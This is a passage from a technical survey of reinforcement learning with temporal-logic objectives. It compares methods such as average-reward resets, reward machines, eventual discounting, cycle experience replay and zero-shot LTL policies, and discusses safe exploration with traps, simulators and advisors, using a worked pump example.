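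The threshold depends on f_min, which the engineer doesn't know. For the always-fast pump, f is about 1/1,100, so the proof requires a penalty of at least 1,100, more than twice the penalty actually needed. If fast mode fails only once in a million steps, the penalty actually needed rises to about 500,000. The engineer therefore has to know how rare failures are to choose the penalty, just as with a discount factor.

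Setting c to an enormous negative number can badly distort the estimated reward rate. With both of the algorithm's step sizes at 0.1, the default in the experiments, a single exploratory reset at c = −500,000 would lower the estimate by about 5,000, when the true rate is 0.5. Much smaller step sizes would avoid such jumps but slow learning correspondingly.

### A policy with too much memory

The guarantee covers only policies that depend on the current product state. Kazemi and colleagues show why with an example that has the requirement F G a and two states, one labelled a. The agent can always stay or move. The best such policy commits, then stays in the state labelled a forever and earns an average reward of 1.

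A policy can stay in a for one step, leave, reset the automaton and come back, then do the same with a stay of two steps, then three, and so on. (Kazemi and colleagues mention only the resets, but the run has to leave a as well, or it would satisfy F G a.) If each round includes one step outside a and one reset with c = −10, the average is about 0.976 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.9998 after 100,000. In the limit it is 1, the same as for the good policy, yet the run leaves a infinitely often and so violates the requirement.

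Q-learning can't produce this policy, because a table with one entry per product state and action can't store an ever-growing counter. But the policy's existence means that a high average reward doesn't by itself prove that a controller meets the requirement. The theorem would not cover an agent with a richer memory, such as a recurrent neural network.

### Why the method covers only absolute liveness

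The proof so far shows that the automaton accepts the part of the run after the last reset. The remaining step is to show that the whole run is good, even with the mistakes before that reset. For an absolute liveness requirement, this follows from the definition, since adding any finite prefix to a good run leaves it good.

The original pump requirement, G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver, doesn't have this property. If the agent broke the pump, waited for the repair, reset the automaton and then ran steady forever, it would earn the best average reward despite having violated the requirement. In effect, the resets put an F in front of the engineer's formula.

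The restriction also ensures that the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement in a communicating MDP is always 0 or 1. If any part of the product allows success, the agent can eventually get there, however often it fails first. The method therefore never has to choose between a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 and one that succeeds with probability 0.6. Earlier methods had to make such choices, and those that rewarded frequent accepting transitions could choose the wrong policy.

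The 2026 paper extends the result to weakly communicating MDPs, such as a pump with a one-time start-up phase, but only for requirements that are fairness properties. Absolute liveness isn't enough, because if a can hold only during start-up, an agent that doesn't make it hold then can never satisfy F a afterwards. G F deliver is a fairness property, so nothing that happens during start-up affects whether it can be satisfied later.

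### Experiments without resets

Kazemi and colleagues tested the method on ten small models against the coin-toss method of Hahn and colleagues and the two-discount method of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the first experiment, they never reset the environment. Good settings for the older methods might not exist under those conditions, so the researchers didn't try to tune them. Instead, they drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each model, from ranges chosen to include settings that worked for the older methods with resets. They trained for 10 million steps with each combination.

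On many of the models, neither older method learned a policy that satisfied the requirement with positive probability under any of the 200 combinations. On every model, the new method reached probability 1 with some combinations, but it was not reliable, since many others failed.

Kazemi and colleagues see the results as evidence that average reward suits continuing tasks better than discounting. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the new method can also reset the automaton and the older ones can't. Testing a discounted method with the same resets would have shown which change mattered. Given how the older methods get stuck, the resets probably explain much of the difference.

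In the second experiment, the older methods could reset the environment and the new one still couldn't. The researchers tuned every method by hand for speed and confirmed with a model checker that the learned policies were optimal. The table shows four of the ten models, with training times in seconds averaged over five runs:

| Model | States | Product states | New method | Coin toss | Two discounts |
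|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

On the ten models, the new method was faster than both older methods on three, slower than both on three, and in between on three. All three methods tied on the other model. The new method was slower on the two largest models, which isn't encouraging for bigger systems, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Roughly equal speed is a good result because the new method had to recover from every mistake on its own.

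The penalties it needed varied a lot. The default of c = −1 was enough for eight models and doublegrid needed −2, but adverse needed −150. The researchers could find these values by trying several and checking the resulting policies with a model checker. A model checker requires a full model of the system, so an engineer with only one real pump can't check policies this way.

All ten models are small enough for a table of values. Kazemi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

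### Meeting the requirement and earning reward

Many controllers have a second goal, such as saving energy or producing as much as possible. The 2026 paper treats the goals lexicographically, so the agent looks for the policy with the highest average of some ordinary reward among those most likely to satisfy the requirement. This reward counts for the whole run, whereas in the earlier ω-regular reward machines of Hahn and colleagues it was discounted and affected only the early part.

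There may be no best finite-memory policy. In the earlier example, where the agent must keep visiting a but earns reward only by staying away, a finite-memory policy must visit a on some fixed fraction f > 0 of its steps, so its average reward is at most 1 − f. Finite-memory policies can still get arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1, because one that stays away for k steps at a time earns an average of k/(k + 2).

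Kazemi and colleagues get such policies from a reward machine with one extra bit:

1. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward. On each step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
2. While the bit is 1, every step costs so much that even the best ordinary reward leaves the agent worse off than the worst step with the bit at 0.
3. The bit returns to 0 when the agent takes an accepting transition.
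4. The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit, but either reset carries a large penalty.

The agent therefore spends most of its time earning reward, but must occasionally show that it can still make progress on the requirement. With β = 0.01, the next demand comes after about 100 steps on average. A small enough β brings the ordinary reward as close to the maximum as the engineer likes. But how small β must be depends on the environment, and the penalty for resetting must grow roughly in proportion to 1/β.

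They tested this on seven models, the largest with 28 states (896 in the product), again without environment resets. Every learned policy satisfied its requirement with probability 1. On the two-state example, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. On the other six, where the best possible average was 0, it ranged from −0.100 to 0.004.

The trained controller can reach the exact maximum by letting β shrink towards zero as it runs, so that demands become ever rarer. The theorem requires only that β tends to zero, which isn't quite enough. If β were 1/(i + 1)² on step i, the expected number of demands over the infinite run would be below 1, and the agent in the two-state example would eventually stop visiting a. With 1/(i + 1), the demands would never stop. In practice a fixed β seems better anyway, because an engineer who wants a pump inspected infinitely often probably wouldn't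 want the gaps between inspections to keep growing.

Wagner and colleagues study constrained problems, which set a minimum probability for one goal and maximise the probability of the other, instead of ranking the two. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving leads to a target or a forbidden state with equal probability. The agent must avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, so it should leave with probability exactly 0.2. To do this, it has to toss a biased coin once, at the start, and stick to the result. If it left with some small fixed probability on each step, it would be certain to leave eventually. A single toss per pump makes sense for a fleet of a thousand pumps, but the owner of just one pump depends entirely on the result of one toss.

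### The petrol station

Kazemi and colleagues give up some requirements to learn from a single run. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, ask whether average reward can express every ω-regular objective in any finite MDP, and find that the answer depends on whether the rewards can use memory.

Their example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car has two states, on the road and at the station. On the road, it can keep driving or turn in at the station, and from the station it returns to the road. Suppose a designer assigns a fixed reward to each transition, and let r be the reward for driving on:

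1. A car that visits the station once and then drives on forever has an average reward of r, because a finite detour contributes nothing to the average.
2. A car that never visits the station also has an average reward of r.
3. If the successful policy has the highest average, then so does the policy that never stops for petrol, which fails.

No choice of numbers can separate the two policies, even though the designer knows everything about this environment. A reward machine solves the problem with a small memory. It counts visits and pays 1 per step while the count is exactly one, and 0 otherwise. A car that stops once then averages 1, and a car that never stops or stops twice averages 0.

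Le and colleagues also prove that the reward function can need memory when the requirement ignores any finite prefix. For example, if the requirement is to visit either of two states infinitely often, no fixed assignment of rewards to transitions is correct for all transition probabilities.

### A reward machine for every ω-regular objective

Their general construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The designer can then find the accepting end components of the product, where the agent can satisfy the requirement forever. A reward of 1 for every step inside such a component doesn't ensure that the agent satisfies the requirement. Suppose an agent has to visit s₁ infinitely often and can either alternate between s₀ and s₁ or loop at s₀. Both states belong to an accepting end component, so looping at s₀ would earn as much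 as alternating.

Le and colleagues therefore use *simple* accepting end components, which allow only one action in each state. The reward machine gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent is in one of the chosen components and takes the prescribed action. If the agent deviates, it never receives another.

For the original pump, without a repair crew, the simple component consists of running steady when ready and waiting when resting. The always-steady policy earns 1 on every step, including rests, and the always-fast policy averages 0. Delivering twice as often earns no extra reward. Every run averages either 0 or 1, so a policy's expected average is the probability that its run settles in a chosen component and follows it. This can't exceed the policy's satisfaction probability, and for some policy it equals the best achievable satisfaction probability. The reward therefore correctly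 scores risky choices that simpler average rewards got wrong, such as the flush that breaks the pump with probability 0.4.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the reward machine has to record every transition it sees and work out the components from that record. Suppose the pump starts in fast mode. After one fast step without a failure, running fast appears to be a way to deliver forever, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. When the pump breaks, the machine records the new transition, fast mode no longer belongs to an accepting component, and the rewards stop. Always running fast therefore averages 0 if fast mode can fail, however rarely, and 1 if it can't. The designer has no discount factor, coin bias or penalty to set.

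This answers one of the questions that Alur and colleagues left open, whether a translation can preserve the best policy without depending on the transition probabilities. They had ruled out average-reward machines that read only the labels, but this one also reads the states and actions. It is also robust, meaning that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. The discounted translations couldn't guarantee this.

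The drawback is the size of the memory. Six transitions can occur in the pump's product, so there are up to 64 sets of transitions to remember. A product with 100 possible transitions has up to about 10³⁰ sets. The largest product in the experiments of Kazemi and colleagues has 15,426 states, which is far too large for this method. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the reward machine needs only one more state than the automaton. This is a strong reason to work out from a real machine's design which transitions can occur.

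### Learning in the limit

A reward machine is only useful if some algorithm can maximise its rewards. Differential Q-learning doesn't qualify here, because the machine never forgets a transition, so the product can never return to an earlier state of memory. Le and colleagues instead solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, they run a known algorithm for discounted reward with these settings:

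- The discount factor is 1 − 1/k.
- The returned policy should be within 1/k of the best discounted value.
- The probability of failing to return such a policy is at most 1/k².

The failure probabilities add up to about 1.6 over all rounds, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As in the coin-toss proof, there is a gap between the best policies and the next best, here in average reward. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value multiplied by 1 − γ approaches its average reward. Once the remaining error is small compared with the gap, a policy that is nearly optimal for the discounted problem must have the best average reward. From some round onwards, every returned policy is therefore exactly optimal.

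Combined with the reward machine, this proof answers the other question from Alur and colleagues by showing that one algorithm can learn every LTL and ω-regular objective in the limit. As far as Le and colleagues know, it is also the first convergence proof for average reward that requires no assumption about which states can reach which others.

The pump example shows how long "in the limit" can be. Suppose for simplicity that the reward is 1 per delivery, which is enough to rank the original pump's two policies correctly under average reward. Steady mode has the higher discounted value only when γ is above 0.999, so the algorithm starts returning it reliably in round 1,001. At the rate given earlier for discounted problems, that round alone needs about 10¹⁵ samples of each state and action. If fast mode fails once in a million steps, the switch to steady mode comes in round 1,000,001, which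 needs about 10³⁰ samples of each.

Le and colleagues suggest reusing what the algorithm learned about the transitions in earlier rounds, which would help, but they report no experiments. Wagner and colleagues, an overlapping group, later built reuse into a similar scheme for visiting states infinitely often. After N samples of each state and action, their algorithm assumes that runs settle within N^(1/4) steps on average and aims for an accuracy of N^(−1/4). It computes the end components directly from the samples, so it doesn't need an exponentially large reward machine. But the pump takes 1,000 steps to settle under always fast, so the assumption becomes true for it only once N reaches 10¹².

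### What neither method can promise by a given date

The two approaches make different assumptions:

| | Kazemi and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | absolute liveness | every ω-regular objective |
| System | communicating (weakly, for fairness properties) | any finite MDP |
| Source of data | one unbroken run | a simulator |
| Setting that depends on the system | penalty c | none |
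| Extra memory | the automaton's states | up to exponential in the number of transitions |
| Tests | models with up to 2,592 states | none |

Both also assume that the agent observes the system's full state. For the original pump, which nobody can repair, only the approach of Le and colleagues applies, and it needs a simulator that can restart with a working pump.

Neither result bounds how many samples are needed to learn a good enough policy. The PAC theorem rules out such a bound for LTL objectives in general, unless the learner knows more about the system. Restricting the objective to absolute liveness doesn't help, because a repairable pump whose fast mode never fails looks the same for a long time as one whose fast mode fails once in a million steps.

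Majumdar and colleagues couldn't use the older low-regret algorithms, which need a communicating product. This product is communicating, so those algorithms could in principle run on it. But their regret bound would apply to the reward collected, including the penalties, and we could draw a conclusion about the requirement from it only if c were low enough.

Differential Q-learning converges only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including the repairable pump's fast mode. Infinitely many fast steps cause infinitely many breakdowns with probability 1, so a training run that never ends violates F (G ¬broken ∧ G F deliver), even as the learned policy converges to one that satisfies it. The engineer therefore has to stop the exploration at some point and leave the learned policy running, but can't tell from the convergence theorem whether that point has come.

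## Making rare rewards learnable for neural networks

Kazemi and colleagues tested only models small enough for a table of values. A robot that observes its position, speed and distance to nearby objects almost never meets the same state twice, so most of its table would stay empty. A neural network can replace the table because it generalises between similar states. The network either takes the automaton's state as an extra input or has a separate set of outputs for each automaton state.

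But a network can't generalise from a reward it has never received. Suppose a pump has to keep filling two tanks, A and B, without ever breaking. The automaton alternates between *need A* and *need B*, and only the step that fills B in *need B* is accepting. Filling a tank takes ten correct valve settings in a row, with four options each time, so a random attempt at a given tank succeeds about once in a million. A 200-step episode has time for 20 attempts, so the agent would fill A and then B, and receive any reward at all, in only about one episode in 5.8 billion.

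### Discounting only at accepting visits

The designer first needs a score that is worth making easier to learn. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a reward of 1 at each accepting visit and multiply all later rewards by γ after each one. Steps between accepting visits cause no discounting. They call this *eventual discounting*. A run with k accepting visits scores

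1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

and a run with infinitely many scores 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. This amounts to the two-discount method with the second factor fixed at 1. Multiplying the score by 1 − γ normalises it, and the result equals the coin-toss score at ζ = γ.

Voloshin and colleagues use an example much like flushing the pump. A safe action leads to an accepting visit on every second step, forever. A risky action has probability α of leading to an accepting visit on every step, forever, and otherwise leads to a dead end. Under ordinary discounting, the risky action scores higher whenever α is above 1/(1 + γ), so raising γ makes this mistake more likely. With eventual discounting, the normalised scores are 1 and α, which are the actions' probabilities of satisfying the objective.

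As with the coin toss, accepting visits before a failure inflate the score. If a policy's failing runs contain O accepting visits on average, the error is at most O · log(1/γ). The policy with the highest score therefore falls short of the best achievable satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O_max

where O_max is the largest O of any policy the learner could choose. If the only choices are always steady and always fast, O_max is 1,000 and the bound at γ = 0.9999 is 0.2. At γ = 0.99 it is about 20, which says nothing about a probability.

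For a neural network, O_max may be infinite. Suppose a network picks fast mode with a small probability q each time the pump is ready. The pump will eventually break, after 1,000/q deliveries on average, and q can be arbitrarily small. With q = 0.001 and γ = 0.9999, the normalised score is 0.99 and the satisfaction probability is 0. Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that such policies would look optimal "until the heat death of the universe".

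They point out that a computer's finite precision makes the number of policies finite, so the bound still applies. This doesn't help much in practice, because a standard 32-bit number can represent a probability of about 10⁻³⁸, which would make O_max for the pump about 10⁴¹.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the highest-scoring policy, which no deep reinforcement learning algorithm guarantees. Xuan and colleagues' warning about γ = 1 applies here too, because no discount shrinks the estimates between accepting visits.

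### Replaying a run with different automaton states

Eventual discounting doesn't make the reward less rare. Voloshin and colleagues address this with *counterfactual experience replay*, which calculates what each recorded step would have earned if the automaton had been in a different state. This is possible because the software has a complete description of the automaton, though not of the environment.

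Suppose the agent happens to fill tank B while the automaton is in *need A*. The step earns nothing, but the software stores three versions of it:

| Assumed automaton state | Next automaton state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *need A* (the real one) | *need A* | 0 |
| *need B* | *need A* | 1 |
| *dead* | *dead* | 0 |

The second version teaches the network that filling B is valuable when B is needed. The network then learns that filling A in *need A* is also valuable, because it leads to *need B*. The agent can learn the two halves separately, and it gets its first reward in about one episode in 52,000 instead of one in 5.8 billion.

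For Q-learning, the software can relabel each step independently. It also adds the automaton's jumps, since these don't move the machine. PPO needs whole trajectories, so the software changes the automaton's starting state and recomputes every later automaton state from the recorded labels. Where the automaton allows a jump, the software adds copies of the trajectory with the jump at different times.

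Voloshin and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, a continuous two-dimensional world called FlatWorld and a simple driving simulator. They compared it with the same learner without replay, using ten runs per experiment. Replay clearly improved the learning curves everywhere except in the driving task. The final policies' trajectories looked right, but the researchers could not compute satisfaction probabilities in the continuous worlds, which they describe as an open problem. Training rollouts were short, from 20 steps for "eventually stay in the yellow region forever" to 500 for driving in circles without crashing.

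Relabelling can't invent events. If the agent never fills either tank, every version of every step has a reward of zero.

### Rewarding progress around a cycle

A sparse reward is even harder to learn from when an easier one is available. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) study agents that should satisfy a formula while collecting as much ordinary reward as possible. In their version of FlatWorld, the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region forever and never enter a blue one. Small purple regions scattered around the map each give a bonus.

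The training objective is the ordinary return plus λ times the score for the formula. A large enough λ gives the formula priority, provided there is a gap between the best score and the next best. However, the agent finds purple regions almost at once but scores nothing for the formula until it has visited all three colours. With counterfactual replay, the trained policy went to a cluster of purple regions and stayed nearby, collecting an average bonus of 103.4 and never completing a circuit.

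*Cycle experience replay*, or CyclER, pays the agent for getting part of the way:

1. Before training, the software searches the automaton for every minimal path from the start to an accepting state, and every minimal path from one accepting state to the next. It calls the latter cycles.
2. The agent runs its policy, and the software records which automaton transitions it takes.
3. At each accepting visit, or when the rollout ends, the software scores the latest stretch against every candidate path or cycle. Each transition on a candidate with n transitions earns 1/n, but only once per stretch.
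4. The software keeps the candidate with the highest total and assigns its rewards to the steps where the agent earned them.

Suppose the agent visits red, then green, and the rollout ends. The automaton also has shorter paths for visiting several colours at once. The path that needs all three colours together gives this run 0, and the path that needs red, then yellow and green together, gives it 1/2. The path red, green, yellow gives it 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, so the software uses that one, whereas the original reward would have given the run 0.

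A transition must earn reward only once per stretch because an automaton can contain a loop that shares some transitions with an accepting cycle but never reaches an accepting state. Otherwise, an agent could go around that loop forever and collect unlimited reward while violating the formula. The policy also has to observe which transitions it has already used.

Shah and colleagues prove that CyclER keeps the policy's satisfaction probability close to the best possible, but the proof relies on a fixed limit on how late a failing run can make its last accepting visit. The pump has no such limit, because the always-fast policy can deliver for any number of steps before the breakdown.

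### When labels are too coarse

CyclER would give the two-tank pump a reward of 1/2 for filling A, but nothing for getting nine of the ten valve settings right, because no label records those settings. Shah and colleagues note that for F G x, CyclER gives the same reward as the unshaped method. They address this by giving each proposition a number that measures how close it is to being true, such as the negative distance to the red region. The agent then earns reward for moving closer to the next transition on the chosen path.

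With a differentiable simulator, the learner could use such distances more directly. The simulator calculates how a small change in an action would change the later states, so the learner can follow the slope of the score instead of estimating it from many trials. A yes-or-no label has no useful slope, so the designer has to replace it with one that rises gradually near the region's edge. The replacement can be partly true where the original label is false, so the policy still has to be scored with the original labels.

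Shah and colleagues tested CyclER in FlatWorld and in two simulated robot tasks. In ZonesEnv, the robot must keep visiting four coloured zones. In ButtonsEnv, it must keep pressing two buttons without touching obstacles that move in circles. Two of the comparison methods, TLTL and BHNR, also reward how close a trajectory comes to satisfying the formula, but without using the automaton. The table shows average accepting visits per rollout, with the ordinary reward in brackets:

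| Method | FlatWorld | ZonesEnv | ButtonsEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER | 2.0 (45.3) | 1.8 (−27.8) | 2.6 (30.4) |
| Counterfactual replay | 0.0 (103.4) | 0.0 (−3.8) | 0.0 (118.8) |
| Counterfactual replay, trained without ordinary reward | 0.8 (30.8) | 0.0 (−2.7) | 0.6 (13.2) |
| TLTL | not tested | 0.0 (−4.0) | 0.0 (9.6) |
| BHNR | not tested | 0.0 (−0.8) | 0.0 (35.8) |

Only CyclER completed the task repeatedly in all three environments. In the two robot environments it also used distances, which counterfactual replay did not have, so those results don't show how much the cycles contributed. The FlatWorld results show their contribution more clearly. All the scores come from the best policies found during training and correspond to about two rounds of a task that should repeat forever.

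The weight λ also mattered. In FlatWorld, CyclER made no accepting visits at λ = 100, but 2.0 at 300 and 2.1 at 400. Shah and colleagues can find a good value only by trying several.

### One policy for many specifications

These methods train a network for a single formula, so if the owner of the two tanks adds a third, training starts again. Several recent methods instead train one policy that can follow formulas it wasn't trained on.

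*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains a policy on short random sequences of goals, each with a set of things to avoid on the way. Finishing the sequence earns 1, touching something forbidden earns −1, and either ends the episode. The sequences get longer and harder as the policy improves. Given a new formula, the software builds an automaton for it, lists the ways to reach an accepting cycle, and turns each into a sequence of goals in which the cycle repeats a fixed number of times. It then picks the sequence with the highest value according to the trained value network, and the policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state.

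After 15 million training steps per environment, DeepLTL completed 16 unseen finite tasks with success rates between 86% and 100%. A formula's difficulty depends mostly on the environment rather than on the formula's length. The policy succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but 82% of the time on a much shorter formula that required avoiding five letters in a small grid.

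For tasks without an end, Jackermeier and Abate counted completed cycles per episode. In a robot world with coloured zones, DeepLTL averaged 4.16 cycles of visiting both blue and green, against 3.14 for GCRL-LTL, the only earlier method that could handle such formulas. DeepLTL discounts every step, because eventual discounting makes no distinction between a task that takes ten steps and one that takes a million. As a result, the best policy under this objective may not have the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The largest discount factor in their experiments was 0.998. At that value, the original pump's fast mode is worth 334 and its steady mode 250.

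Looking at a whole sequence helps the agent plan. If it has to visit blue and then green, the nearest blue zone may be the wrong one. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, argue that conditioning on sequences also has a cost, because a policy trained on short sequences does worse on longer ones. Their method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current goal and the things to avoid. It makes three other changes:

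- Avoidance is a constraint instead of a penalty. A second value network estimates the worst violation still to come, and training puts more weight on safety in states where that estimate is bad.
- Where the sensors allow it, the policy sees only the distances to the current goal and to whatever it must avoid, whichever colours these are.
- If the agent can't reach a goal within a time limit, it tries another one that the automaton allows.

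On four long finite tasks in the zone world, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time and DeepLTL 87%. On four shorter tasks, the rates were 99% and 91%, but DeepLTL took fewer steps when it succeeded (220, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL). Guo and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing one goal at a time can miss a solution. If the agent enters a room to reach its first goal and the door locks behind it, it may be unable to reach the second.

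In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) return to sequences but describe each step more compactly. If a transition accepts the label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the network receives the formula a ∧ ¬c instead of the list. It can then reuse what it has learned about a and about avoiding c. An attention mechanism lets later goals influence how the agent pursues the current one. Jackermeier and colleagues report better results than existing methods across a wide range of tasks.

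### How finite rollouts stand in for "infinitely often"

Guo and colleagues ran the most demanding tests of endless tasks in this group. They made the test episodes ten times as long as the training episodes, which meant 750 steps in a letter grid and 10,000 in the zone world. For recurrence they counted completed cycles, and for persistence the unbroken steps in the target region at the end of the rollout. They averaged both counts over runs without a violation and reported the violation rate separately:

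| Requirement | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three letters forever, avoid three others | 102.1 cycles, 0% | 48.3, 9% | 22.8, 30% |
| Blue and green forever, avoid two colours | 55.2 cycles, 7% | 30.0, 39% | 30.0, 37% |
| Blue, yellow and green forever, avoid magenta | 32.8 cycles, 3% | 15.7, 38% | 14.6, 40% |
| Reach yellow and stay, avoid the rest | 8,136 steps, 3% | 7,337, 13% | 5,584, 14% |

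GenZ-LTL is clearly the best of the three, but a 7% violation rate over 10,000 steps is poor for a controller that never stops. If the risk per step stayed constant, only about one run in 1,400 would reach a million steps without a violation, and the probability of satisfying the objective forever would be 0.

The number of accepting visits also doesn't estimate the satisfaction probability. For the original pump, it counts deliveries, so short tests favour the always-fast policy. Averaging only over unbroken runs makes the comparison more misleading. If fast mode fails once in a million steps, a 10,000-step test would give it 10,000 visits and a violation rate of 1%, against 5,000 visits and 0% for steady mode. Many readers would think that a reasonable trade, even though fast mode is certain to fail eventually and steady mode never fails.

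Judging the finished controller includes asking whether a longer test or a proof could settle the matter. During training, these counts are more useful for detecting problems.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

The clearest warning sign is a shaped reward that rises while accepting visits stay at zero. In both robot tasks, policies trained with TLTL or BHNR improved their own shaped scores but never completed the task. Shah and colleagues plotted the shaped and unshaped rewards side by side, and with CyclER the unshaped reward began to rise shortly after the shaped one. If the unshaped reward never rises, the agent has probably found a way to earn partial credit without finishing. A high ordinary reward with no accepting visits, as with the purple regions, suggests that λ is too small or the formula reward is too rare.

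A single accepting visit can also be misleading. In one FlatWorld run, a policy trained with counterfactual replay and no bonus completed the circuit once, turned around, and made no obvious progress towards completing it again. Rollouts have to be long enough for several circuits, because a test that stopped at the first accepting visit would have counted this run as a success.

Visits can also thin out slowly, which a total hides. The engineer can split a long rollout into equal windows and count the visits in each, keeping failed runs in the average. For the original pump, the expected deliveries are:

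| Steps | Always steady | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 500 | 632 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 500 | 233 |
| 2,001–3,000 | 500 | 85 |

The problem is already visible in the second window. Recording the longest gap between visits and the share of runs with no visit in the last window also helps, because a few very active runs can keep the average high while others have stopped visiting. None of these checks would detect the pump that fails once in a million steps, because its windows would look almost identical for the first several thousand steps.

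## Staying safe when mistakes are permanent

An exploratory action can permanently break a real machine. The convergence proofs for a single unbroken run assume that the agent can always return to a state it has left, and that it keeps trying every action forever. The original pump can't recover from a breakdown, and an agent that keeps trying fast mode is certain to cause one eventually.

Suppose a learner runs the pump in steady mode but tries fast mode on 5% of its steps. Each step then has a 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 chance of breaking the pump, so the pump lasts 20,000 steps on average. By then the learner has tried fast mode about 1,000 times and seen one failure, on the last try. After that the pump delivers nothing whatever the learner does, so the learner learns nothing more about running a working pump.

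Exploring less only postpones the breakdown. If the learner tries fast mode on its nth choice with probability 1/n, it makes about 21 fast steps in its first billion choices. The pump survives them with probability 98%, but the learner finds out almost nothing from 21 steps about a failure that happens once in a thousand fast steps. And because the attempts never stop, the pump still breaks eventually with probability 1.

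### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if reaching it makes regret, the shortfall from the best policy, grow in proportion to time. No algorithm can avoid traps in every environment. In the paper's example, action a gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. The agent has no data before its first action, so in at least one of the two environments, that action leads to the trap with probability at least 1/2.

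In Yang and colleagues' look-alike worlds, a learner with resets could wait for an informative sample. Here the first step reveals everything, but the information comes too late for a learner that cannot reset. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) likewise shows that, without further assumptions, a policy that learns online to achieve the best average reward may not exist.

Some definitions of regret hide this problem because they compare each action with the best one available from the agent's current state. A broken pump delivers nothing under any policy, so a learner that breaks it incurs no further regret. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to keep this kind of regret low across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

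Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a more general version. They consider agents guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every environment that a computer program could describe. The argument runs as follows:

1. Such an agent must keep testing every course of action, because an untested one might turn out to be far better.
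2. If the agent repeatedly gets a recognisable opportunity to cause some event with at least a fixed probability, its tests will eventually cause that event.
3. Taking the event to be the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which it no longer has such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated".

The theorem assumes that an agent cannot receive near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that did could stop exploring. Always running the pump in steady mode earns only half the maximum reward per step, so an agent of this kind would still have reason to try fast mode.

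The theorem is a good reason for an engineer not to require optimality in every conceivable environment, and to give the learner some knowledge it would otherwise have to get by breaking things.

### Breaking only simulated pumps

The learner can explore in a simulator, where no real pump can break. The engineer then installs the finished policy on the real pump with all exploration turned off. This means also turning off the randomness built into many neural-network policies, because a policy that still picks fast mode once in a thousand choices would break the pump after about a million choices on average.

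The simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. If fast mode fails once in 100 steps in the simulator instead of once in 1,000, the best long-run policy is still to always run in steady mode. But if the simulator leaves out the failure, the learner chooses fast mode, and the real pump lasts 1,000 steps on average.

Kosoy argues that this remedy is unavailable for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft when the simulation doesn't fully capture the physical world. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) add in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, where their behaviour is often unpredictable. The motivating example in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) is a Mars rover,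 which will meet terrain and weather that its training didn't include, and whose parts will degrade. A pump in a heated building is a much easier case, and a fixed policy may be enough.

### Asking someone who knows

Another way to avoid learning from disasters is to let the agent consult a person. In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and about an advisor, and can hand any decision to that advisor. It works like this:

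1. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If not, it delegates the decision.
3. It updates its beliefs from what happens and from what the advisor does, and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

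The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must take a best action with at least some minimum probability. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first: either fast mode is harmless and the advisor would choose it at least 10% of the time, or it can break the pump and the advisor would never choose it. After the advisor makes 44 delegated decisions without using fast mode, the probability that it is harmless falls to about 1%, and the agent has learned this without breaking a pump.

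With the other quantities in Kosoy's bounds held fixed, a planning horizon 10,000 times longer increases the number of delegations only tenfold. However, the method depends on the advisor's judgment. An operator who sometimes runs the pump fast, unaware that the pump then fails once in a million steps, would teach the agent that fast mode is safe.

Plaut and colleagues extend the idea to infinitely many states, without resets or prior knowledge. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its state is too unlike those it has seen before. Over time, its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero. This result assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, less reliably as the similarity decreases.

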